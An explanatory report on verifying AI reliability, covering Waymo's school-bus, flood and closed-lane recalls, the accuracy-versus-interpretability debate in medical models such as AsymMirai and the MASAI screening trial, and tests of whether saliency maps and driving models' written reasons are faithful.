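American drivers generally must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a stop sign that folds out from the side, is extended. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away along the left side, past the stop arm.

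NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened investigation PE25013 on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

*Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was partly blocking the driveway and the car couldn't see the flashing lights or the stop sign. If so, the failure was at least partly in perception, or in what the sensors could detect from that position. But children getting off a bus are a reason to wait even when the lights are hidden, so the planner may also have been at fault.

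Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded many more cases. The city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), counted 19 violations since the start of the school year in a November letter to Waymo, an average of 1.5 a week. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. On 5 December, Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

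The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and consisted of a software update that Waymo had already installed. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved the car on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The recall update stopped the feature from overriding the requirement to wait.

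On this account, perception had recognised the bus, because the cars had stopped or were stopping for it. The fault was that the software wrongly predicted what the bus would do, and the planner gave that prediction more weight than the stop arm. But the account is Waymo's own, and Waymo left blank the form's separate space for the cause. The account also doesn't establish why the Atlanta car set off. The first event that Waymo traced to this fault happened on the same day as the Atlanta incident, but Waymo described a car that slowed to 5 mph and said it had found the event through its own monitoring.

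In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for evidence that could locate each fault, including video of every incident alongside the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. Where these didn't fully explain the car's behaviour, Waymo was to add more views of perception and planning. The requested evidence resembles the log that helped investigators in Tempe, but Waymo's answers aren't public.

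### Violations after the repair

Waymo installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November. Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place, and Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 violations it reported came after that letter, but some of those cars may still have been running the old version. Violations after the rollout are harder to explain this way. On 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute while students got on, according to the district's account in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

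Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. That was five more in about four or five weeks of school, or roughly one a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. With so few cases, the true rate could easily have stayed the same.

One of these violations had a different cause from the one in the recall. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus on the other side of the road, in daylight and clear weather. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

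The immediate error was human. The system seems to have asked because it hadn't determined whether the signals were on, although Waymo may have required a person to confirm this at every such stop. Either way, a rule in the system allowed the car to pass a bus after one wrong answer. The November update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not have prevented this.

The NTSB opened its inquiry on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). Its preliminary account doesn't yet give a probable cause.

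On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced PE25013 with RQ26006, a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the 2025 repair was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, but that the agency kept the total confidential. The repair didn't end the violations, but the majority doesn't show that it had no effect, because the period after it may have been much longer than the period before and Waymo's fleet was driving more miles.

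Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That would be good evidence if the count is complete and Waymo's cars still met school buses as often. At the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, there would be only a 5% chance of going even two school weeks without one by luck. Waymo's claim covers about five months of school. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer records it and somebody decides to issue one. NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, which had documented far more violations.

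### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Two other recalls in 2026 preceded the closed-lane failures of that autumn. The first followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed and drove on. Perception therefore detected the hazard, though it may have misjudged the depth, and the wrong response came from the planner or a fixed rule.

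Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it narrowed their operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads that might flood. Engineers can check a restriction like this by looking at where and when the cars may drive, without understanding the network. The disadvantage is that Waymo can't offer rides on those roads when the restriction applies.

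The other recall concerned freeway construction. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles, all of which had received new software by 29 June.

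Waymo wrote that the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the signs, which suggests a perception fault. For the Bay Area cars, it gave two possible causes: the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which would be a planning fault, "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone, which would be a perception fault.

Perception and planning failures are hard to separate here because a closed lane isn't an object like a car or a pedestrian. The perception system can detect every cone and still not identify the lane as closed, since that depends on how the cones line up and whether they take precedence over the painted markings and the map. Even when the perception system identifies the closure correctly, the planner has to weigh it against other dangers, such as a fast car approaching from behind.

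The June software addressed both possible causes and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Even so, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, when cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder of another freeway while trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

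California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV calls the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and notes that the new incidents followed corrective actions taken after incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo also paused its freeway service in other states but planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

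On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It had not finished a remedy for the closed-lane recall by the end of November, so it kept the cars off freeways. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances and says that they caused no collisions or injuries and that its cars outperform comparable human drivers. The published accounts don't identify the cause of the autumn incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether perception, the planner or a fixed rule was at fault.

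The other recall did follow a collision. A Waymo had obeyed a police officer's hand signals at an intersection, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Losing sight of the officer was a limit of perception, but a person would normally remember the instruction. Waymo's software may also have been at fault for not keeping it, much as Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Waymo finished this update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

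### How crashes can be rare while violations continue

Passing a stopped school bus causes an injury only if a child steps into the road at that moment and the car fails to stop. If one violation in 1,000 injured somebody, Austin would see one such injury about every 18 years, at 1.5 violations a week and 36 school weeks a year. An injury that rare would barely affect Waymo's crash rate.

Waymo's crash comparison leaves out the closed-lane incidents because it doesn't cover freeways. A single error at full speed on a freeway could kill several construction workers.

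Waymo argues that its cars can still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. It claims in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that they have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that no Waymo had hit a child in the Austin school-bus incidents by March. This evidence counts against the claim that the cars often injure people. But the law requires drivers to stop because a child may be hidden behind the bus until it's too late to brake, and a car that doesn't stop depends entirely on its detectors and brakes to avoid hitting that child.

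Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and on 12 January five of them passed the same bus as the Waymo. Before Waymo decided on the 2025 recall, its safety board considered how often human drivers do this, but the recall report gives no figures. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter for both Waymo and human drivers. A fault in Waymo's software can also affect thousands of cars, while one driver's bad habit affects only one. Near Burlingame, for example, three Waymo cars entered the same closure.

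### Why a repair is hard to confirm

If a fault comes from a hand-written rule, an engineer can find the line of code, change it and check which situations it affects. A learned system usually has no such line, so engineers typically add examples of the failure to the training data and retrain the network, which can alter millions of weights. Nobody can tell from reading the new weights whether the failure is gone or a new one has appeared. Waymo doesn't say in its recall reports how much its repairs relied on retraining and how much on explicit rules.

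Adding a rule such as "stay still while the stop arm is out" solves only part of the problem. The rule is easy to check as code, but the car follows it only when its perception system recognises the arm.

Repairs can also have side effects. The feature for priority vehicles existed before August 2025 and caused this failure only when Waymo changed the predictions the feature relied on. Engineers therefore have to test more than the repaired behaviour after any repair. The 2025 update contained other changes to how the cars dealt with school buses, so a later fall in violations wouldn't show which change had worked.

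A sensible first test of new software is to replay recordings of the old failures through it. This can show that a problem remains, but not that it is fixed, because the software may have learned to handle only those particular scenes. Waymo validated its 2025 update before installing it, but violations continued.

Stronger evidence requires new encounters, which are few when the scene is rare. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, it takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000. A hundred encounters without a failure would be weak evidence, because a car that fails once in 1,000 has a 90% chance of getting through 100 without failing. One failure during the test raises the number needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

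A car that meets the target may still not pass. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the *n* in this calculation. Neither that number nor the agency's count of failures is public, so outsiders can't calculate the failure rate before or after the repair.

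The rule also assumes that encounters are independent. If 3,000 cars pass the same well-marked closure, they mostly repeat one trial and reveal little about a closure with fewer cones, at night or on a bend. The three failures near Burlingame probably also had a single cause.

Waymo can stage some encounters with school buses instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. In December 2025 it tested its software with Austin's school buses and worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. Such tests can show whether the perception system recognises the buses' signals. They would probably not have revealed the failure of 12 January, when the car stopped correctly but a person gave it the wrong answer.

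## Pneumonia risk and breast screening: does explainability cost accuracy?

An interpretable model would make repairs like Waymo's easier to check, but many researchers believe that such models are less accurate. Medicine offers better evidence on this trade-off than driving does, because medical researchers have built interpretable and opaque models for the same task and compared them.

### The asthma rule

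In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one set of patients, the networks had an AUC (the chance of ranking a random patient who died above a random survivor) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs.

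Another model was a list of rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was really in the data, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have discharged people who badly needed treatment.

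The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma data, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

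A held-out test would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model scores better on such a test by learning patterns like this one. The X-ray network of Zech and colleagues similarly scored better by recognising hospitals. Caruana adds that the unrepaired pneumonia model would suit a health insurer, who wants to predict outcomes under existing care, but not a doctor who is choosing the care.

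### How the additive model works

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalised additive model. This kind of model has a separate curve for each input, such as age or temperature. It reads a score off each curve and adds up the scores:

log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

A doctor can check every step of the model's calculation. The model adds up contributions to the log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. The starting value, β₀, is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If a patient has both and nothing else about them changes the total, it is at least −0.85, which converts to a probability of at least 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.85), or 30%.

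Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. With curves that bend, the model can learn that risk is flat up to the age of 50 and climbs steeply between 66 and 90. Caruana and colleagues then added terms for ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. A person can view each of these terms as a heat map, so the whole model can be shown in 56 pictures.

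They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. They also built a model of the same kind to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The AUCs were:

| Model | Interpretable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
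| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The 1990s neural network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so it was roughly level with the best additive model. The test group probably included only about 470 deaths, so differences this small could be due to chance. Still, the results on both tasks show no sign that interpretability reduced accuracy.

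The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor can delete or redraw that curve without retraining the rest. It learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is the same. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned this about chest pain too, but nobody noticed because the readable rules of the 1990s didn't include it. Rejecting the network because of what else it might have learned was therefore a good decision.

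Reading a model has limits, though. The hospital readmission model has 4,456 terms, far more than anyone could review, so the researchers show only the six that added most to each of three patients' risk. A reader also has to know enough medicine to recognise a bad curve. That is easy for asthma, but the pneumonia model's age curve jumps at 86, and the researchers couldn't tell whether doctors treat patients that old differently or the model is wrong.

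### Where the idea of a tradeoff comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known statement of the tradeoff in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He compared single decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions, with random forests, which take a vote among many trees. The forest made fewer errors on all ten datasets. On the letter-recognition dataset, the error rate was 12.4% for the tree and 3.4% for the forest. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the result.

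In 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI with a chart in which models become less accurate as they become easier to explain. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected that the chart was not based on data and had no units on either axis. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a tradeoff. She also asks whether it is fair to compare a 1984 tree algorithm with a 2018 neural network and conclude that interpretable models are worse.

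Rudin's claim is strongest for data that come as a table of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of past arrests. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors, but three learned rules were about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. But this is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS isn't one, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

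Her experience with New York's power grid is more relevant. The algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and fixing these improved predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Caruana and colleagues found a similar problem in their data after noticing an odd shape in their heart-rate curve. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered all normal rates as zero.

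### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin also makes a theoretical argument, based on an observation by Breiman. A researcher who wants a formula that uses five of 30 variables has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and many will predict almost equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. He took it as a warning against treating any one formula as the truth. Rudin concludes, more hopefully, that if a large and varied set of models is nearly as accurate as the best one, the set probably includes a simple model.

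Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that the set is large when the outcome is noisy, meaning that the inputs don't fully determine it. Suppose the best possible model is wrong about 10% of patients because their survival depends on things nobody recorded. In a test on 4,352 patients, chance alone can shift the measured error by about 0.9 percentage points either way, so many models look equally good. If the best model is wrong only 0.1% of the time, chance shifts the measured error by about 0.1 points, and far fewer models look as good as the best one. Noise also makes complicated models perform worse, because they tend to fit chance patterns in the training data, and this pushes developers towards simpler models.

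Breiman's results partly fit this account. The forest's advantage over the tree was large for letters, where the right answer is nearly always clear, and small for diabetes, where the forest's error rate was 24.2% and the tree's was 25.3%. But the argument is not a guarantee, because it assumes that simple models can closely imitate complicated ones. Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can be computationally very hard.

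Rudin accepts that image recognition is different. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so there is little noise, and very complex networks dominate the field. Her argument therefore gives little support for a simple pedestrian detector, at least in clear weather. It may apply better to predicting whether a pedestrian will step into the road, which is much noisier.

### Prototypes and concepts

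An additive model needs inputs that are informative on their own. The brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether a picture shows a sparrow, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. Researchers have instead tried to make the last steps of an image network readable.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network that recognises 200 species of bird by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, called prototypes. Rudin is one of the co-authors. An ordinary network first turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a few hundred features. The network has ten prototypes for each species, and each is the description of a patch from a real training picture, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. For each prototype, the network finds the closest cell, at distance d, and calculates

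similarity = ln[(d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε)]

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The smaller the distance, the higher the similarity. In one picture of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.954 for that species' head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The network multiplies the similarities by weights, adds them up for each species and chooses the highest total.

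On pictures cropped to the bird, this approach reached 84.8% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for an opaque network from 2015. The gap was wider on uncropped pictures, 81.1% to 84.1%. Chen and colleagues also tested the method on car models, where it came within three points of the opaque networks it was built on, and a combination of several prototype networks reached 91.4%. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), which lets the parts of a prototype shift to fit the bird's pose, reached up to 87.8% on uncropped birds. That is better than the 2015 network, but a six-year-old network is a weak basis for comparison.

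These explanations are faithful because the similarities determine the answer. But the first network, which defines what counts as similar, is as opaque as any other. The deformable version sometimes matched a prototype with a part of the picture that a person would not consider similar. The explanation shows which two patches the network matched but not why it matched them.

A concept bottleneck is another way to make the last step readable. The network first predicts a list of named features, and a second stage uses only that list to give the answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the idea on the same birds, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and on 36,369 knee X-rays that the model had to grade for arthritis. The best version got about 20% of the birds wrong, compared with about 17.5% for a standard network, but was slightly more accurate on the knees.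 If the model mistakes a wing's colour, a person can also correct that entry and see whether the predicted species changes.

The concept names may explain less than they appear to, though. During training, a setting called λ determines how heavily mistakes about concepts count compared with mistakes about the final answer. The researchers set it to 1 for knees but only 0.01 for birds, where this value gave the best accuracy. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same settings and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on them. It also notes that every training picture of a species had the same attributes. A network could therefore recognise the species first and then list its attributes without using the part of the picture that shows the wing, and the list would make this shortcut look like sound reasoning.

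CW-Net, in the next section, applies a related idea to driving, at some cost in driving performance.

### Mirai and AsymMirai

The comparison is closer for breast cancer, because researchers built an interpretable model to imitate a specific opaque one, Mirai. Mirai is a neural network that uses a mammogram (a breast X-ray) to predict whether a woman will develop breast cancer in the next five years. Its developers trained it on images from 56,786 patients.

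*AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) tested what Mirai relies on by replacing one breast in the images with a mirrored copy of the other. Mirai consistently predicted low risk, even when the image showed a lesion that needed attention. It evidently depends on differences between the left and right breasts.

The researchers, who again include Rudin, then built a simpler model around this finding. AsymMirai uses the same kind of first network as Mirai to extract features from each image. It then subtracts the features of one breast from those of the other at each location, takes the largest difference and averages the result over two views. A doctor can see on the mammogram which area produced the score. The two models had these AUCs on the same patients:

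| Cancer within | Mirai | AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 3 years | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

When predicting cancer within a year, Mirai wrongly ranks 16 of every 100 pairs of women and AsymMirai 21, nearly a third more. The differences at one and five years are statistically significant, so the simpler model, AsymMirai, is less accurate here. Donnelly and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.92 at three years for AsymMirai, but only for 183 patients in whom it had highlighted the same tissue at successive screenings, so this result doesn't apply to women at their first screening.

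In return, doctors can spot some of AsymMirai's errors. It scored one woman too high because a breast implant was missing from one of the images, and another because of poor positioning. Both causes were visible in the highlighted area. Mirai correctly rated the first woman as low risk but also got the second wrong, and a doctor could not have spotted that error from its output. The highlighted area doesn't fully explain AsymMirai's scores, though, because the features AsymMirai compares come from an opaque network.

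The choice of patients can affect measured accuracy as much as the choice of model. An earlier evaluation of Mirai included mammograms from women already being examined for a suspected problem. When Donnelly and colleagues removed these, Mirai's five-year AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.71, a drop as large as the gap between the two models. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, a 2025 review, cites a five-year AUC of 0.67 from another study, compared with 0.61 for a standard clinical formula.

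Mirai's scores vary even more on a related measure, the C-index, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports scores between 0.76 and 0.81 on test sets from the US, Sweden and Taiwan. Among Mexican women, *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found 0.63 overall and 0.55 on one make of machine. The margins of error are wide, and AsymMirai might do just as badly there. But a hospital choosing between the two models would learn more from testing them on its own patients than from the published gap.

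### London's case for trials

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine should not insist on explanations if they make a model less accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they still don't know exactly how lithium stabilises mood. They use both drugs because experience or trials showed that the drugs help. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls this position reliabilism and describes its reasoning as an argument from consistency, meaning that medicine should judge AI models by the same standards of evidence as other treatments.

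London adds that convincing explanations have misled doctors. For a long time, surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because in theory this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. He also thinks interpretable models can lead people to treat a correlation as a cause.

He replies to the asthma example that the model was correct about the risk of dying under existing care, which really was lower for asthma patients. It would be a mistake to use the model to judge who would be safe without that care. Every patient's outcome partly reflects treatment, so deleting the asthma curve doesn't make the rest of the model a reliable guide to who can go home.

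This is a good objection to the repair, but people still need to read the model. The researchers in the 1990s noticed the mismatch between the two questions because they saw a rule that made no medical sense. A trial in which the neural network chose who went home might also have revealed the mismatch, but only after some patients had been harmed.

London and Rudin partly agree. Rudin suggests a rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. London objects to giving up accuracy, which this rule wouldn't require. They differ over cases like Mirai, where the interpretable model is less accurate. London would choose the more accurate model if it had passed proper tests, while Rudin doubts that a test score captures what doctors lose when they can't find a model's errors.

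The comparison with drugs has a weakness. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, although patients differ. An image model's output also depends on the X-ray machine and how staff position the patient, and its developer may change the model in an update. London asks for tests in several settings and continued checks after release, which reduces the problem but makes testing much more expensive.

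Some researchers prefer to keep the opaque model and add post-hoc explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a model and make better decisions with it. Rudin replies that an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the doctor doesn't know which cases those are.

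### The Swedish screening trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden was the kind of test London asks for. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. The software looked for existing cancers, whereas Mirai predicts future ones.

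The trial also counted interval cancers, those that doctors diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one was due. This made it possible to estimate how many cancers each kind of screening had missed. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the counts of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*:

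| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity (the medical term for recall) was statistically significant, and false alarms did not increase. Lund University also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

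The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Gommers and colleagues had designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and the result narrowly met that standard. They told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not large enough to show that AI-supported screening was better.

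Based on the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screening might have found some of the additional cancers anyway, and some might never have caused harm. The figures therefore don't yet show how much patients benefited, although most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones, which are generally easier to treat when found early.

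The trial supports London's view that doctors can establish the value of a system without knowing why it gives each score. It doesn't settle whether explainability reduces accuracy, because it had no group of women screened with an interpretable model. It also tested radiologists and software together, so it can't show how well the software would perform alone.

### Why a similar trial is harder for cars

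A robotaxi company could also assign rides at random to robotaxis and human drivers, but injury crashes are much rarer than interval cancers. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers, about one in 53,000 five-mile trips would involve an injury crash, while about one in 570 women had an interval cancer after standard screening.

This obstacle is manageable for injuries. If robotaxis have about 80% fewer injury crashes, a million such trips in each group would produce about 20 injury crashes with human drivers and 4 with robotaxis, which is enough to tell them apart. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in less than two weeks. Deaths are harder to compare, as they are in Waymo's ordinary record. At the national rate, each group would need about 1.8 billion miles to produce an expected 20 deaths with human drivers, which is around nine years of driving at Waymo's 2026 pace.

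The trial would also face obstacles unrelated to numbers. A robotaxi can injure a pedestrian who never agreed to take part, whereas a misread mammogram harms the woman who was screened. Passengers might refuse the vehicle they were assigned, and the trial would compare robotaxis with professional drivers, not with everyone else on the road.

In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram before anyone made a decision, so a person could catch the software's mistakes. A driverless car has to act within a second or two. A safety driver would provide some protection, but a trial would then measure the car and driver together, and the Tempe crash showed how poorly a person may watch a system that rarely fails.

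Doctors also usually find a missed cancer later, because the tumour grows. But if a car fails to detect a pedestrian who happens to step back in time, there may be no record outside the company's data, and even the company may not notice.

Finally, a long trial may report on software that nobody uses any more. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. Screening software also changes in that time, but driving software can change faster. Waymo changed its software several times in one year just to deal with school buses, floods and closed lanes.

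## CW-Net and other attempts to make driving networks explain themselves

A randomised trial of driverless cars would be slow, and a good crash record doesn't show that the next software release is safe. A reliable explanation of each driving decision could reveal a fault before it causes a crash. Researchers have tried heat maps that mark the influential parts of a picture, models that write out reasons for their driving, and CW-Net, a planner that uses named concepts to score possible paths. They test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the output changes.

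### Heat maps and a test with random weights

The simplest heat map uses the gradient, as the attacks on stop signs did. Instead of the network's error, the software looks at the score S for one answer, such as "pedestrian", and calculates how it would change if each pixel value changed slightly:

importance of xᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is one pixel value. The vertical bars drop the sign, so a value counts whether raising it would increase or decrease the score. One backward pass through the network gives the results for every pixel. The software typically keeps the largest of each pixel's three colour results and displays it as brightness.

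The map shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score, which can be very different from how much the pixel contributes to it. Suppose a score is the sum of two pixel values, capped at 1, and both values are 1. Lowering either to 0.99 leaves the score at 1, so the map is black at both pixels, even though the score would fall to 0 if both were 0.

Gradient maps of real pictures also tend to look speckled, so researchers have devised methods that produce cleaner maps. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values as it works back through the network, and often produces a crisp outline of the object.

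In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The network could then no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained its answers should have changed completely. Plain gradient maps did change. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed while the randomised layers were near the output, and still traced the object's outline. A simple edge detector, which has learned nothing, draws similar outlines.

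A pedestrian has many edges, so a map of this kind could show a clear pedestrian even if the detector had not relied on one. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it identifies the cause. A heat map also marks a place without showing how the network classified it. If the map highlights a pedestrian's legs, the network may have recognised them as legs or misclassified them as a post.

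### Models that write out their reasons

A written explanation can name both a driving decision and the object given as the reason for it. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes text about them and outputs a path for the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes one that first writes a short reason, such as that the car will move left because a lorry has stopped on the right, and then outputs a path of 64 points spaced a tenth of a second apart.

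NVIDIA built a set of training examples for this. For each one, the labeller chose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a list of 15, then named only the causes of those decisions. The causes had to be visible before the car acted, so that the model wouldn't learn to cite events that hadn't happened yet. On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only paths.

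This gain doesn't show that the reasons are faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its path. Learning to write reasons might help a model interpret traffic even if it plans without using them. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the path in some designs doesn't depend on the written reason, because the model produces both from the same image features. Alpamayo plans its path from the written reason but also directly from the image features, so it can drive without relying on the reason.

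Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 examples. One version had received extra training by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). An annotator judged whether each reason the model gave fitted the scene. The extra training often improved the path even where the reason was no better or even worse. The study is small and relies on human judgment, but it gives little support to the idea that better driving came from better reasons.

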